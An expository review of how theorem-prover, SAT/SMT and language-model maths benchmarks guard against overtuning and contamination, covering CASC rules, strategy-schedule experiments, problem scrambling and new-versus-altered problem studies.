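Withholding the new release is still the main defence against tuning. Under CASC's 2026 rules, *Design and Organization*, the draw favours new problems until they fill half of each category or run out. The limit on similar problems still applies, so a contributor cannot fill the quota with many variants of one theorem.

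The organisers also scramble every problem. A program removes the comments, shuffles the statements and randomly rewrites some of them in equivalent forms. It may turn "A and B" into "B and A", a = b into b = a, or "if A, then B" into "B, if A". These changes preserve the meaning but can affect the search, because a prover may process statements in the order it reads them and find a proof quickly only because that order happens to be a lucky one. A developer who tuned a prover to the library's original order could lose that advantage in the contest.

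In version 4.8, Vampire's developers made every strategy in the new higher-order schedule reshuffle the problem. On average, this cancels the effect of the organisers' scrambling. A strategy that works for only one particular order will also do badly in the developers' own tests, so they are less likely to choose it. Drodi runs some strategies a second time on a randomised version of the problem.

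However, scrambling leaves a lot unchanged. The rules include nothing about renaming symbols, and the problem files keep the instructions that load shared axioms from other files. A program could recognise many old problems by the names in them, or at least tell which branch of mathematics they came from. Only the ban on storing information about individual problems and their solutions forbids this. The developers of VIP, a newcomer in 2026, say their prover ignores problem names, file paths and comments when choosing a strategy.

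Entrants must use the same command-line settings for every problem in a division. This stops a developer from picking settings by hand for each problem, but the prover can still inspect the problem and pick them itself, as any automatic mode does. The rules therefore also forbid choosing a strategy based on individual problems. Any machine learning must generalise enough that the prover is not specialised to particular problems. The panel may disqualify a prover it considers problem-specific.

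The rules give no number for "enough". One way to judge is by how finely a prover divides the library. Machado built Prover9's decision tree by running the prover's strategies over TPTP. The tree sorts problems into 74 classes by features such as the number of statements and symbols. If it covers all 25,000 problems, the average class has about 340, and a setting that happened to suit one problem would have little influence on the strategy chosen for a class that size. Some classes may be much smaller, though, and a strategy chosen for a class of three problems would be close to a stored answer.

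The disclosures in Sutcliffe's 2026 proceedings show how much the rules let developers use the library. Zipperposition's developers designed its strategies by inspecting TPTP problems by hand. FindProof's developer divided its running time according to results on problems from earlier contests. iProver detects some mathematical theories, including groups, rings and lattices, and adapts its options to them. These choices apply to broad kinds of problems, and each could help a user who has problems of that kind. They also make a prover likely to do better on the kinds of problems in TPTP than on others.

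In some divisions CASC has had to trust entrants not to tune their provers to the contest problems. The large-theory division of 2016 tested provers on problems with very many axioms, most of them irrelevant to any one proof. The organisers took the problems from three already public collections, and the 2016 edition of CASC's *Design and Organization* told entrants that they were "expected to honestly not use" these for tuning or training beforehand. The organisers also left the problems unscrambled to let provers exploit the natural structure of a large theory. They kept symbol names consistent across problems and supplied separate training problems with solutions, so that a prover could learn during the contest.

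That design tested a valuable ability, since real users also work within one theory for a long time and a prover ought to learn from its earlier proofs. It also removed two defences against tuning. An entrant who trained on the public problems beforehand would have gained an advantage, and nobody could have told from the results alone whether it came from that training or from learning during the contest.

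### Results on old and new problems

If provers were badly overtuned, their scores should fall on problems their developers had never seen. CASC has published separate counts for new problems since 2001, and Sutcliffe and Suttner took success on those problems as evidence against overtuning. The counts need careful reading, as the first year shows. The table gives TPTP's published results for the 2001 division in which provers had to show that a set of statements contains no contradiction.

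| System | Solved of 34 old problems | Solved of 56 new problems |
|---|---|---|
| GandalfSat 1.0 | 21 (62%) | 27 (48%) |
| GandalfSat 1.1 | 23 (68%) | 23 (41%) |
| E-SETHEO csp01 | 5 (15%) | 39 (70%) |
| SCOTT 6.0.0 | 26 (76%) | 15 (27%) |
| MACE 2.0 | 16 (47%) | 9 (16%) |
| DCTP 0.1 | 1 (3%) | 19 (34%) |

SCOTT was the best system on the old problems and came second to last on the new ones. A plausible explanation is that the new problems were of a different kind, which suited E-SETHEO and DCTP but not the other systems. Overtuning is less plausible, because the same reasoning would imply that E-SETHEO and DCTP had been tuned to problems that nobody had seen. A system can therefore do worse on new problems because it was overtuned, because the mix of problems changed or because the new problems were harder, and its scores alone are not enough to tell which.

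Re-running earlier versions of a prover helps separate these causes. An old version cannot have been tuned to problems added later, so its result gives some idea of how hard they are. The next table shows six of the 13 systems in the 2002 main division, from results published by TPTP.

| System | Solved of 112 old problems | Solved of 63 new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Vampire 5.0 | 99 (88%) | 59 (94%) |
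| Vampire 2.0-CASC | 99 (88%) | 53 (84%) |
| E-SETHEO csp02 | 97 (87%) | 48 (76%) |
| E 0.7 | 90 (80%) | 41 (65%) |
| Gandalf c-2.5 | 87 (78%) | 42 (67%) |
| Otter 3.2 | 44 (39%) | 16 (25%) |

Vampire 5.0 solved the same number of old problems as Vampire 2.0, the previous year's version, and six more of the new problems, which the developers had not seen. If they had spent the year fitting Vampire to the library, the newer version should have solved more of the old problems. The sample is small, however. If Vampire 5.0 solved every new problem that Vampire 2.0 did and six more, chance would produce a result this one-sided about 3% of the time. The evidence is weaker if each version solved some new problems that the other missed.

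The other systems all did worse on the new problems. E fell by 15 percentage points, Gandalf by 11 and E-SETHEO by 10. Otter fell by 14 without any new tuning, since it was the same version that had competed in 2001. Harder problems could therefore explain most of the decline for E and the others. Otter is an imperfect control, because its developers may also have used earlier versions of the library and a weak prover may react differently to a harder test. But these results show no clear sign of serious overtuning.

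Waldmeister's results are the best evidence for the critics. *The State of CASC* reports that it solved all 70 unit equality problems in 2002 but only 56 of 70 in 2003, when new problems about lattices appeared. A lattice is an algebraic structure with two operations, such as taking the smaller and the larger of two numbers. The perfect score suggests that the test had become too easy for Waldmeister, and the drop suggests that some of its success was limited to the kinds of equations already in the library.

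The fall does not prove overtuning, because the lattice problems may have been hard for every prover. Waldmeister's long run of wins suggests that its rivals struggled with them too. The evidence for overtuning would be stronger if a rival that usually lost to Waldmeister had solved most of the 14 problems Waldmeister missed. Whatever the cause, a user who relied on the score of 70 out of 70 would have expected too much of Waldmeister on lattice problems.

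When the organisers began to withhold the library in 2001, only one of the 90 problems in the unit equality division was new. Both versions of Waldmeister in the contest failed to solve it, while E, SCOTT, Otter and Bliksem solved it. One problem is too few to support a conclusion, but the other 89 were not new, so withholding the library did nothing for this division at first.

CASC has again been short of new problems. Contributions to TPTP have slumped, and Sutcliffe reports that in 2024 new problems made up far less than half of the selection in every division that drew on the library. The results published by TPTP show no new problems in the higher-order division in 2024, and TPTP lists none for 2025 either. According to TU Wien Informatics' *VAMPIRE Proves Itself* (2025), Vampire won all eight divisions in 2025, the first clean sweep in CASC's history. It won the higher-order division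 using only problems that had already been published.

In the higher-order division of 2024, Vampire 4.9 produced proofs for 463 of 500 problems, and its predecessor, Vampire 4.8, for 447. Sutcliffe attributes the improvement mainly to strategy schedules better optimised for TPTP problems. Because the test included no new problems, the results don't show how much of the gain would carry over to other people's problems. The explanation for first-order problems is more encouraging. Sutcliffe credits part of Vampire's improvement there to work on avoiding overfitting when building schedules, along with the early submission.

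### New problems from old families

The organisers are right that success on new problems rules out one form of overtuning, because a prover cannot have stored a solution or a special setting for a problem its developers have never seen. But new problems often resemble old ones. A contributor may add twenty theorems to a theory already in the library, or a research group may submit another batch from the same application. A prover tuned to the old problems will do well on the new ones and may still fail in a field that TPTP does not cover.

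Tuning to the problem library could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a prover solves 90% of problems from families represented in the library and 30% of all others. If a contest has 50 new problems, 45 of them from familiar families, the prover will solve on average 40.5 of those and 1.5 of the other five, or 42 in total. That is 84% on new problems against 90% on old ones, a gap that looks harmless. But a user whose problems all come from an unfamiliar field would see a success rate of 30%.

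New problems also tend to arrive in groups. In 2024 the division for problems with arithmetic had ten new problems, and each required a proof that two differently written programs generate the same sequence of integers. cvc5 solved most of them, but the other systems, including Vampire, the division's winner, had difficulty with them. Because all ten problems involve the same type of task, the results provide a lot of evidence about that type, but they are closer to one observation than to ten of how provers handle new problems in general.

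The machine-learning rule runs into the same difficulty. Vampire 5.0.1, the 2026 winner, can use neural networks to decide which statement to work on next. Its developers trained them on TPTP and, during training, checked them on a random part of the library that they had held out. The networks did worse on this part than on the training problems, but still better than Vampire without them. The developers conclude that the networks generalise to "problems similar to those used in training". They are right to limit the claim, because TPTP contains large groups of near-variants, and a random split will usually put some members of a group in the training set and others in the test. The check shows that the networks have learned more than individual problems, but not how well they work on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

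The International Planning Competition, which began in 1998, applies a stricter idea of novelty. A domain is a type of task with its own objects and actions, such as delivering parcels by lorry, and each problem within it specifies the parcels, lorries and destinations. Generating a thousand new delivery problems would be easy, but the main difficulty is adapting to a new domain, which is why Malte Helmert calls a published domain "effectively burned" in the summary by Fichte and colleagues.

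For about ten years, developers in the planning competition tuned their programs while the organisers were still releasing the test problems, and nobody had defined a rigorous way of scoring. The organisers tightened the rules in 2008. Devising a new domain takes far more thought than writing new problems in an existing one. The main branch of the planning competition had held nine contests by 2023, whereas CASC takes place every year and could hardly find a new branch of mathematics for each division each time.

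Few of CASC's new problems are new by the stricter standard used in planning. A lattice problem added to TPTP next year will be a familiar kind of task for iProver, which already has settings for lattices. Developers could apply the planning standard themselves without waiting for new contributions. They could remove every lattice problem from the library before building a schedule or training a network, test the result on lattices, and repeat this for other fields. The average over fields would be a better guide to performance on a new subject than a random split, although it would not measure performance on subjects that have no problems in TPTP.

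## Experiments on how tuned provers perform on unseen and rewritten problems

Researchers can rarely tell from CASC's results why a prover did worse on new problems, because those problems may also have been harder or of a different kind. They can separate these causes in a controlled experiment by dividing a collection of problems at random, tuning a prover on one part and testing it on the other. The two parts are about equally hard and contain a similar mix of problems, so if the prover does clearly worse on the second part, tuning is the likely reason.

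### How developers build a strategy schedule

Much of the tuning goes into the strategy schedule. Vampire has more than 200 options, and a strategy sets a value for each one. Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues (2025) write in *The Vampire Diary* that the prover's behaviour is so chaotic that even experts often guess wrongly which options suit a problem. Since 2010 the developers have therefore used a program called Spider to find strategies and combine them into schedules. Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda (2024) rebuilt and tested this method in *Regularization in Spider-Style Strategy Discovery and Schedule Construction*.

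The search begins with a problem that none of the strategies found so far can solve. The program tries random settings on it until one works. It then varies the options one at a time and keeps any change that makes the proof faster. If a change barely affects the time, the program prefers the option's default value. It then runs the improved strategy on every problem in the collection, records the times and moves on to another unsolved problem.

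Improving a strategy on a single problem could easily make it worse on others, but the preference for default values prevents this. The improved strategies solved their own problems about four times faster and solved 9% more problems overall. Without the preference for defaults, they would have solved 16% fewer.

Once there are enough strategies, the program builds a schedule greedily. At each step, it adds the strategy and running time that solve the most additional problems per extra second. It can also give more time to a strategy already in the schedule.

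An invented example shows how this rule can overfit. A developer has four training problems, two held-out problems and ten seconds of running time. The table shows how long each of three strategies takes to solve each problem, with a dash where it fails.

| Problem | Used for | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training | 2 s | – | – |
| 2 | Training | 2 s | – | – |
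| 3 | Training | – | 3 s | – |
| 4 | Training | – | – | 5 s |
| 5 | Test | 5 s | – | – |
| 6 | Test | 7 s | – | – |

The greedy rule starts with A, which solves two problems in two seconds. It then adds B for three seconds and C for five, and the schedule solves all four training problems. But the schedule solves neither of the held-out problems, 5 and 6, because it stops A too early. If the developer dropped C and ran A for seven seconds, the schedule would solve three training problems and both held-out ones. The developer couldn't tell this from the training results, because A solves no more training problems in the extra five seconds.

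### The experiment on Vampire

Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda took 7,866 first-order problems from TPTP, leaving out those known to have no proof. They searched for Vampire strategies on 120 processor cores for 20.1 days and found 1,096, which together solved 6,796 of the problems. Vampire's default strategy solved 4,264 in about two minutes per problem. A schedule built from the strategies found in the first two hours could solve 5,403 in the same time. A full day of searching raised this to 6,197, and all 20 days to 6,449.

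At the time, CASC allowed two minutes on eight cores. The recorded times implied that a single schedule could solve 6,789 problems within that limit, all but seven of the problems that any of the strategies could solve. Bártek and colleagues concluded that CASC needs many unseen problems each year to avoid becoming mainly "a competition in memorization".

When run, this schedule solved only 6,612 problems, although it had been built from results on the same problems. Of the 178 it unexpectedly missed, 121 had recorded times exactly equal to the time the greedy rule had first allotted. Many of those times turned out to be unusually short by chance. The rule favours such times because they make a strategy look faster than it is, so a schedule can overfit to timing noise as well as to the problems.

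To measure performance on unseen problems, the researchers split the collection at random 50 times, each time building schedules from 80% of the problems and testing them on the other 20%. For each split, they discarded every strategy that the search had found while working on a test problem. The table gives average results for schedules of about 32 seconds, scaled to the full 7,866 problems. The last four rows show regularised variants of the greedy rule, which are meant to reduce overfitting.

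| Rule for building the schedule | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic greedy rule | 5,986 | 5,616 | 370 |
| A few thousandths of a second more per strategy | 5,971 | 5,621 | 350 |
| 10% more time per strategy | 5,946 | 5,626 | 320 |
| Some credit for solving a problem again | 5,955 | 5,641 | 314 |
| More weight on the number of problems solved | 5,905 | 5,704 | 201 |

The basic schedule solved 76% of the training problems and 71% of the test problems. Most of the benefit of tuning therefore carried over to unseen problems, where the schedule solved 1,352 more problems than the default strategy in about a quarter of the time.

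The basic rule ranks strategies by the number of newly solved problems, n, divided by the extra time. The most successful variant replaces n with n to the power 1.7. Under the basic rule, solving one problem in two seconds scores 0.5 and solving two in five seconds scores 0.4. Under the variant, the first still scores 0.5, but the second scores 3.25/5 = 0.65 and ranks higher. The variant therefore favours strategies that solve several problems over those that suit only one. The resulting schedule solved 81 fewer training problems but 88 more test problems.

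Fitting a schedule more closely to the training problems widened the gap between training and test performance. For a time limit of about two minutes, the researchers computed the best possible schedule. This took more than 16 hours, compared with less than a minute for the greedy rule. The best schedule solved 45 more training problems than the greedy one but only 8.5 more test problems. Longer time limits also widened the gap, up to about three minutes. The researchers think the greedy rule uses the extra time to target individual training problems. Beyond three minutes the gap narrowed again, which surprised them. Searching for more strategies almost always improved the test score too, though only slightly for short schedules.

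Randomly splitting the problems into tuning and test sets measures the effect of tuning well, because the researchers know exactly which problems the schedule was built from. But the split leaves close variants in both sets, so measuring performance on a new kind of problem requires test problems from another source.

### Problems from other sources

*Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (Chvalovský, Suda and Urban, 2026) reports such a test on neural networks that choose which statement Vampire should work on next. The researchers trained the networks on earlier successful proofs of problems from TPTP and from the libraries of three proof assistants, Mizar, Isabelle and Coq. The table shows the share of problems that Vampire's default strategy solved without a network and with one trained on the same library. The researchers held out no TPTP problems for testing.

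| Library | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mizar | 32% → 67% | 31% → 62% |
| Isabelle | 43% → 59% | 44% → 54% |
| Coq | 9% → 33% | 8% → 15% |

Without a network, Vampire did about as well on the test problems as on the training problems, so the two sets were similarly difficult. With one, it did about five percentage points worse on the test problems for Mizar and Isabelle, but 17 points worse for Coq. The researchers had split the Mizar and Isabelle problems at random, but for Coq they held out entire packages, each a separate body of theory, so the training set contained no closely related theorems from those packages. They suggest that this stricter split may explain the larger drop, in which case testing on a random split misses much of the overfitting.

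The networks did worse still on libraries they weren't trained on, where Vampire usually solved fewer problems with a network than without one. The one exception was a network trained on TPTP, which helped with Mizar problems. But TPTP contains 1,840 problems taken from Mizar, and when the researchers removed these and trained again, the benefit soon disappeared. They suspect that the networks mainly learned to handle how each library writes its problems, rather than how to search for proofs in general.

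A single network trained on all four libraries did almost as well on each as a network specialised for that library. That is enough for people who use only those four, but it doesn't show how well the network would do on a library it wasn't trained on.

The same study compared networks with ordinary tuning. After 20 days of searching, 569 ordinary strategies had collectively solved 12,720 of 15,500 TPTP problems, and 244 strategies guided by networks had solved 13,195. The two sets together solved 13,247, only 4% more than the ordinary strategies alone. The gain was larger when time was limited to about 12 seconds per problem. A schedule using both kinds then solved 76% of the problems, compared with 68% for one using only ordinary strategies. These results are from the training problems, so they don't show how much of either gain would carry over to unseen ones.

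Ordinary tuning can also fail to transfer. Chvalovský and colleagues searched for a good single strategy for each library. The one they found for TPTP beat the default strategy on Mizar problems but did worse than the default on Isabelle and Coq problems.

A schedule of many strategies is less risky, because some of them may suit the new problems even if others don't. Bhayat and Suda (2024), in *A Higher-Order Vampire (Short Paper)*, used 3,914 higher-order TPTP problems to build one, then tested it on 5,000 problems that Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool generated. The new version of Vampire solved 2,425 within 30 seconds each, while the previous version solved 2,179. But the new version also used a new reasoning method, and the two ran on different computers, so the schedule may account for only part of the improvement.

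They also compared two ways of building a schedule. They built one from a single run of each strategy on each problem. For the other, they ran the promising strategies repeatedly on randomly shuffled versions of the problems, so that one lucky run counted for less. With a limit of one second, the second schedule solved about 90 more of the TPTP problems and 426 more of the Sledgehammer problems. At 30 seconds, it solved 50 more TPTP problems and 31 more Sledgehammer problems, and its lead on the Sledgehammer problems disappeared at about 300 seconds. This precaution against overfitting therefore helped with problems from another source, at least under short time limits. Even so, the developers built a separate schedule for Sledgehammer, which suggests that they expected tuning on Sledgehammer problems to work better.

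### Rewriting problems to prevent lookup

Researchers can rewrite old problems instead of finding new ones. A program that has stored the answer to a problem should fail if it no longer recognises the problem. Weber's *Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks* tested whether SMT-COMP's rewriting was thorough enough to prevent programs from looking up stored answers.

SMT-COMP draws its problems from a public library that also gives most of the answers. In 2015 its organisers scrambled each problem much as CASC's do, shuffling the assertions (the statements that must all hold together) and rewriting some of them in equivalent forms. They also replaced the names with x1, x2 and so on, in order of first appearance in the original file. Because of this numbering, anyone could match a scrambled problem to its original by numbering the names in the library's version the same way and sorting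 both versions by a fixed rule, which made the files identical.

Weber wrote a cheating solver that looked up the answer to each problem. It was right on all 154,238 problems and never took more than 37 seconds. He compared it with an imaginary solver that matched the best time of any real entrant on each problem. The imaginary solver failed on 482 problems and took 223 times as long in total.

Weber's remedy was to assign the numbers at random. This makes recognising a scrambled problem as hard, in general, as deciding whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from their labels. No fast method was known that works in every case, but Weber warned that many actual problems might still be easy to recognise. He saw no sign that anyone had cheated in this way. Most entrants published their source code, and winning brought little except recognition, which a cheat would lose.

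The sorting method also showed that 30,799 of the 196,375 problems in the SMT library were redundant, differing from others only by scrambling. One problem appeared in 1,499 versions. If a random split of the library puts such copies in both the tuning and test sets, the test includes problems that the developers have already used for tuning.

### Why a harmless change can alter the result

A solver can fail on a rewritten problem even if it has not memorised the original. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, measured how much the order of assertions affects the widely used solvers cvc5 and Z3. They ran the solvers on about 60,000 reordered versions of problems from SMT-COMP and from two kinds of program analysis, with a 20-minute limit.

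A problem counted as unstable if the standard deviation of its solving times was at least as large as their average. If a solver ran out of time on some versions, the problem instead counted as unstable when the solver's success rate was clearly between 5% and 95%. Among randomly chosen SMT-COMP problems, 6% were unstable for cvc5 and 5% for Z3. Among harder problems, which at least one of the solvers had failed to finish in time, the shares were 12% and 14%. Across all categories, the shares ranged from 0% to 29%. In some cases, one reordered version took almost no time, while the original took nearly 16 minutes.

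*Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues, 2024) explains why reordering a problem file can change how long a solver takes. A solver must often choose between options that look equally good, and it typically picks by their order in the file. Suppose it has to guess first whether A or B is true. Starting with A might lead to a contradiction after ten steps, and starting with B only after ten million. Reordering the file can change the first guess and so the whole search, even if the solver has never seen the problem.

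A solver tuned to a file's exact wording should usually solve the original faster than rewritten versions, but if the search is merely chaotic, rewriting should help about as often as it hurts. Evans and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the original's time usually lies near the middle of the range of times for the rewritten versions, which points to chaotic search rather than memorisation.

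Biere and Heule (2019), in *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, compared the two explanations on a larger scale. They ran seven leading solvers from the 2017 SAT Competition on 20 versions of the 2016 and 2017 competition problems. On the 2017 problems, scrambling had little effect on the ranking, and the same solver won on every version. Individual scores changed, with some rising and others falling. With one light reordering, the solver Glucose solved ten more problems than on the originals, a gain of the size that many papers present as evidence that a new technique works.

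The 2016 problems were already public when developers prepared their 2017 entries, so the solvers had probably been tuned on them. On the 2017 problems, the seven solvers' total score averaged 1.1% lower across the rewritten versions than on the originals. On the 2016 problems from practical applications, it averaged 2.8% lower, which Biere and Heule say could be a coincidence or a sign of overfitting. On the 2016 problems designed by hand, the average was slightly higher than the original score, which weakens the case for overfitting. If these solvers were overtuned to the exact form of the older problems, the effect was small.

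### Solvers that AI agents have tuned or rewritten

AI agents can now do this tuning and also rewrite the solver's code. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a system called SATLUTION and gave it five solvers and the problems from the 2024 SAT Competition. Over 70 cycles, AI agents planned changes, edited the code and received the results, while other programs checked the solver's answers.

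The team tested the evolved solvers on the 2025 competition's problems, which the agents had not used. The three best solved 347, 345 and 344 problems. In the team's own runs, that year's human-designed winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. This is better evidence than a random split of the 2024 problems, because each year's competition includes new submissions. The size of the lead is less certain, because Biere and Heule found that reordering a problem set of similar size could change a solver's score by ten. The lead would also be less impressive if the team had chosen the three solvers by their 2025 scores, because the top score among many versions is partly luck.

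In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had agents change cvc5's options but not its code. The agents made 4,545 proposals over about nine weeks, and a separate program measured each one on training problems from the 2025 and 2026 competitions. This program counted crashes as successes until the team corrected it in the second week.

On problems not used for training, the tuned versions solved on average 7.8% more than the official cvc5 in 2026 and 6.8% more in 2025. They did better in ten of 13 divisions in 2026 and in eight in 2025. The largest gain the team highlights was in problems about multiplying whole numbers, where the number solved rose from 481 to 640. However, the training and test problems came from the same two years' selections, so the agents had probably worked on problems closely related to many of the test problems. The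 official results also came from the competition's records, not the team's computers, and the difference in hardware may account for part of the gain.

Agents have also written a complete solver for linear arithmetic. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) reports that the tuned version solved more problems than two established solvers, opensmt and yices, both on the public library and on the 2026 competition's selection from it. But the established solvers ran with their default settings, which gave the new one an advantage. A search for code copied from existing solvers found only trivial overlaps. The developers acknowledge that they cannot control what the language model saw in training, so a list of the problems they used for tuning no longer covers everything that may have influenced the solver.

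*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for agents that write a SAT solver for one type of problem. The agent receives 80% of the problems for training and has no general internet access. It can submit a solver for evaluation up to ten times, but it sees only the results on the training problems, so it can't adjust the solver to the withheld 20%. The withheld problems are of the same type, which is appropriate because the aim is a specialised solver.

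## Experiments on how language models perform on new and altered problems

Vampire's developers know which problems they used to build a strategy schedule, so they can set others aside for a fair test. Outsiders usually don't know which problems were in a language model's training data. Researchers therefore write new problems that cannot have been in that data, or change old ones enough that a memorized answer no longer helps.

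Experiments on new and altered problems use three main designs. The first tests a model on problems written after its training ended. This largely removes contamination, but the new problems may be harder than the old ones. The second changes the numbers, names or wording of an old problem. Comparing each altered problem with its original controls for topic, although the change itself can make the problem harder. The third, for models that write formal proofs, states the same mathematics with unfamiliar definitions. This tests how far a model depends on one library, but gives little evidence about contamination.

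### What a ten-point gap can mean

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 old problems and 70 of 100 new ones. If both sets are random samples from larger collections, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.061

or 6.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 22 points. A model that was equally good at both kinds of problem would show a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about 10% of the time. To reduce the margin of error from 12 points to 5, the researchers would need about 570 problems in each set.

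Running a model several times on the same problems is a poor substitute for testing it on more problems. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on contests that often had only 30 problems. It gave each model four attempts at every problem and calculated the margin of error as if the 120 results were independent. For a model that scores 50%, this gives a margin of about 9 points either way. But if the model always solved the same 15 problems, the extra attempts would add no information, and the margin for other problems of the same kind would be 18 points. Repeated runs do show how much a score varies when the problems stay the same. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), one small model's score on a 2025 contest ranged from 20.4% to 23.3% over six evaluations.

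If a larger test confirms the gap, chance is no longer a good explanation, but three others remain. The training data may have contained the old problems, the new problems may be harder, or the model may be brittle. A brittle model does well on familiar kinds of problem and badly on equally hard ones that look unfamiliar, even if it has memorised no particular answer.

Two controls help to separate these explanations. One is an older model, unchanged since its release, whose training ended before either set was published. The other is a group of people who took both tests. The table shows how to interpret a ten-point gap in the newer model's scores.

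| Older model's score on the new problems | Human score on the new problems | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 points lower | About 10 points lower | The new problems are harder |
| About 10 points lower | Unchanged | Models are brittle |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Contamination of the newer model |

Neither control is perfect. An older model that solves only 5% of the old problems can fall by at most five points, and it may be less brittle than the newer one. The human contestants may have been weaker in one year, or may have practised on the old problems. Each control also adds sampling error. If the older model solves 60 problems in each set, the newer model's gap is ten points larger, with a margin of error of about 18 points. That margin is smaller if the two models tend to fail on the same problems.

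### Newly held contests

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), an early study of this kind, compared scores on GSM8K, a public set of word problems, with scores on GSM1k, a new set written to match it. Yi-6B-Chat had the largest gap, falling eight points from 43.7% to 35.7%. Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 75.2% to 69.0%. With more than a thousand problems in each set, the eight-point gap is about four standard errors, so it is much stronger evidence than the ten-point gap in the example above.

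Models soon became too good at school arithmetic for such comparisons to be useful, so researchers moved on to contest problems. MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests models within hours or days of a contest. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

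The researchers used human results to adjust for difficulty. If contestants at a certain rank scored 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2024, a model that scored 50% in 2025 should score about 55% on the 2024 problems. On AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected on the 2024 problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, which solved a third of the 2025 problems, scored about 40 points higher than expected. The discrepancy was much smaller on HMMT, which is a useful check because brittleness or a general weakness on new problems should have affected both contests. The researchers attribute the difference to HMMT being less prominent, which makes its problems less likely to be in training data.

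Even a newly held contest may contain familiar problems. Researchers searched online and found problems similar to 8 of the 30 from the 2025 AIME and one from HMMT. Most of these contest problems were easy, and the researchers thought the overlap did not affect the overall results.

Old problems are not always familiar to models, either. *EEFSUVA* (2025) collected older olympiad problems from outside the West, which one might expect models to know from their training data. Models did worse on them than on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where GPT-5 scored 38%. A lower score on new problems than on old ones would therefore be misleading if the old ones came from a famous contest and the new ones from an obscure tradition.

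AIME and HMMT are now too easy to separate the leading models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 reached 97% on both in 2026, and MathArena has retired them. MathArena now draws questions from new research papers, publishes a new set almost every month and drops each set after three months. Models can run calculations during the test but have no internet access, so they can't look up the paper.

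Dekoninck and colleagues report that models' scores on problem sets published before and after the models' release are "almost always very consistent". This is good evidence that the monthly tests are largely free of contamination. It is weaker evidence about older benchmarks, because a question published a month before a model's release has had little time to enter its training data.

Individual monthly scores can still be misleading. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 64.2% on the September questions and 45.7% on the October ones, a fall of 2.2 standard errors by the project's formula. This overstates the evidence, because the formula treats two attempts at each of the 47 October questions as 94 independent results. GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4.1 also fell, by between one and seven points, which suggests that the October questions were slightly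 harder. With five models compared over three months, it would also be unsurprising for one large change to occur by chance. The formula also fails for scores near 100%, giving an upper limit of 101.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol's August score of 96.5%.

### Changed numbers, names and settings

The best-known early experiment with altered problems was GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues built in 2024 from 100 GSM8K problems. They changed names and numbers or added clauses, and the models of the time lost accuracy. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven types of changes to the same 100 problems, each at several strengths. The stronger models handled most changes in wording and format, and only GPT-4o mini, a small older model, lost much of its accuracy when the researchers added distracting text.

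The differences are larger on contest problems. *VAR-MATH* (2025) replaced the numbers in problems from AIME and another American school contest. Small models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, did much worse on the altered versions, while the leading models' scores fell less. The researchers attribute the drops to contamination and to the fragility of testing each problem in only one form. But they gave credit only when a model solved every version of a problem, which lowers scores by itself. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each of three versions would solve all three only 51% of the time.

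In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) made five variants of each of 1,051 Putnam Competition problems from 1938 to 2024. In four of the variants, they only renamed the variables, using descriptive words, unrelated nouns, misleading terms or random letters. In the fifth, they changed the setting and the answer but tried to keep the same plan of proof.

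For example, in a problem from 1938, the solver must find the proportions of a buoy, made of a cylinder and two cones, that give the greatest volume for a fixed surface area. Renaming the radius "monument" does not change the mathematics. In the fifth variant, the buoy has only one cone, of half the height. The solver can still write down the volume and area, eliminate a variable and differentiate, but the answer is different.

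The researchers tested 18 models. Renaming usually lowered scores by a few points at most, but changing the setting lowered them much more. With a changed setting, OpenAI's o3 fell from 51.5% to 38.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.4% to 63.5%, and Grok 4 from 60.1% to 45.5%. Each of these drops is at least six standard errors on the 1,051 problems, so chance can't explain them. On average, the five strongest models lost 10 to 12 points more from a changed setting than from renaming.

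Faulty variants also cannot explain much of the loss. A language model wrote the variants and other language models checked them, but the researchers inspected 10% by hand, about 105 variants, and found no substantive errors. The true share of faulty variants is therefore probably below 3%.

Greater difficulty is harder to rule out as a cause of the fall in scores. In the original buoy problem, the ratio of height to radius is 2√5/5. In the variant, it is a root of 15x³ − 32x² + 96x − 128 = 0, roughly 1.552. The solution plan is the same but the algebra is messier, and human solvers would probably make more mistakes too. Hao and colleagues would need human scores on both versions to measure how much of the fall comes from the added difficulty.

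They attribute the drop mainly to the models' inability to carry a proof plan over to a changed setting. To test this, they took problems that a model had solved in their original form but failed when altered, and gave the model the opening of an expert's solution. Across four models, this often led to a correct solution when the problem had only been renamed, but had no clear effect when the setting had changed. The result fits their explanation, but the opening stopped at the first equation, which may have been too little help for a harder problem.

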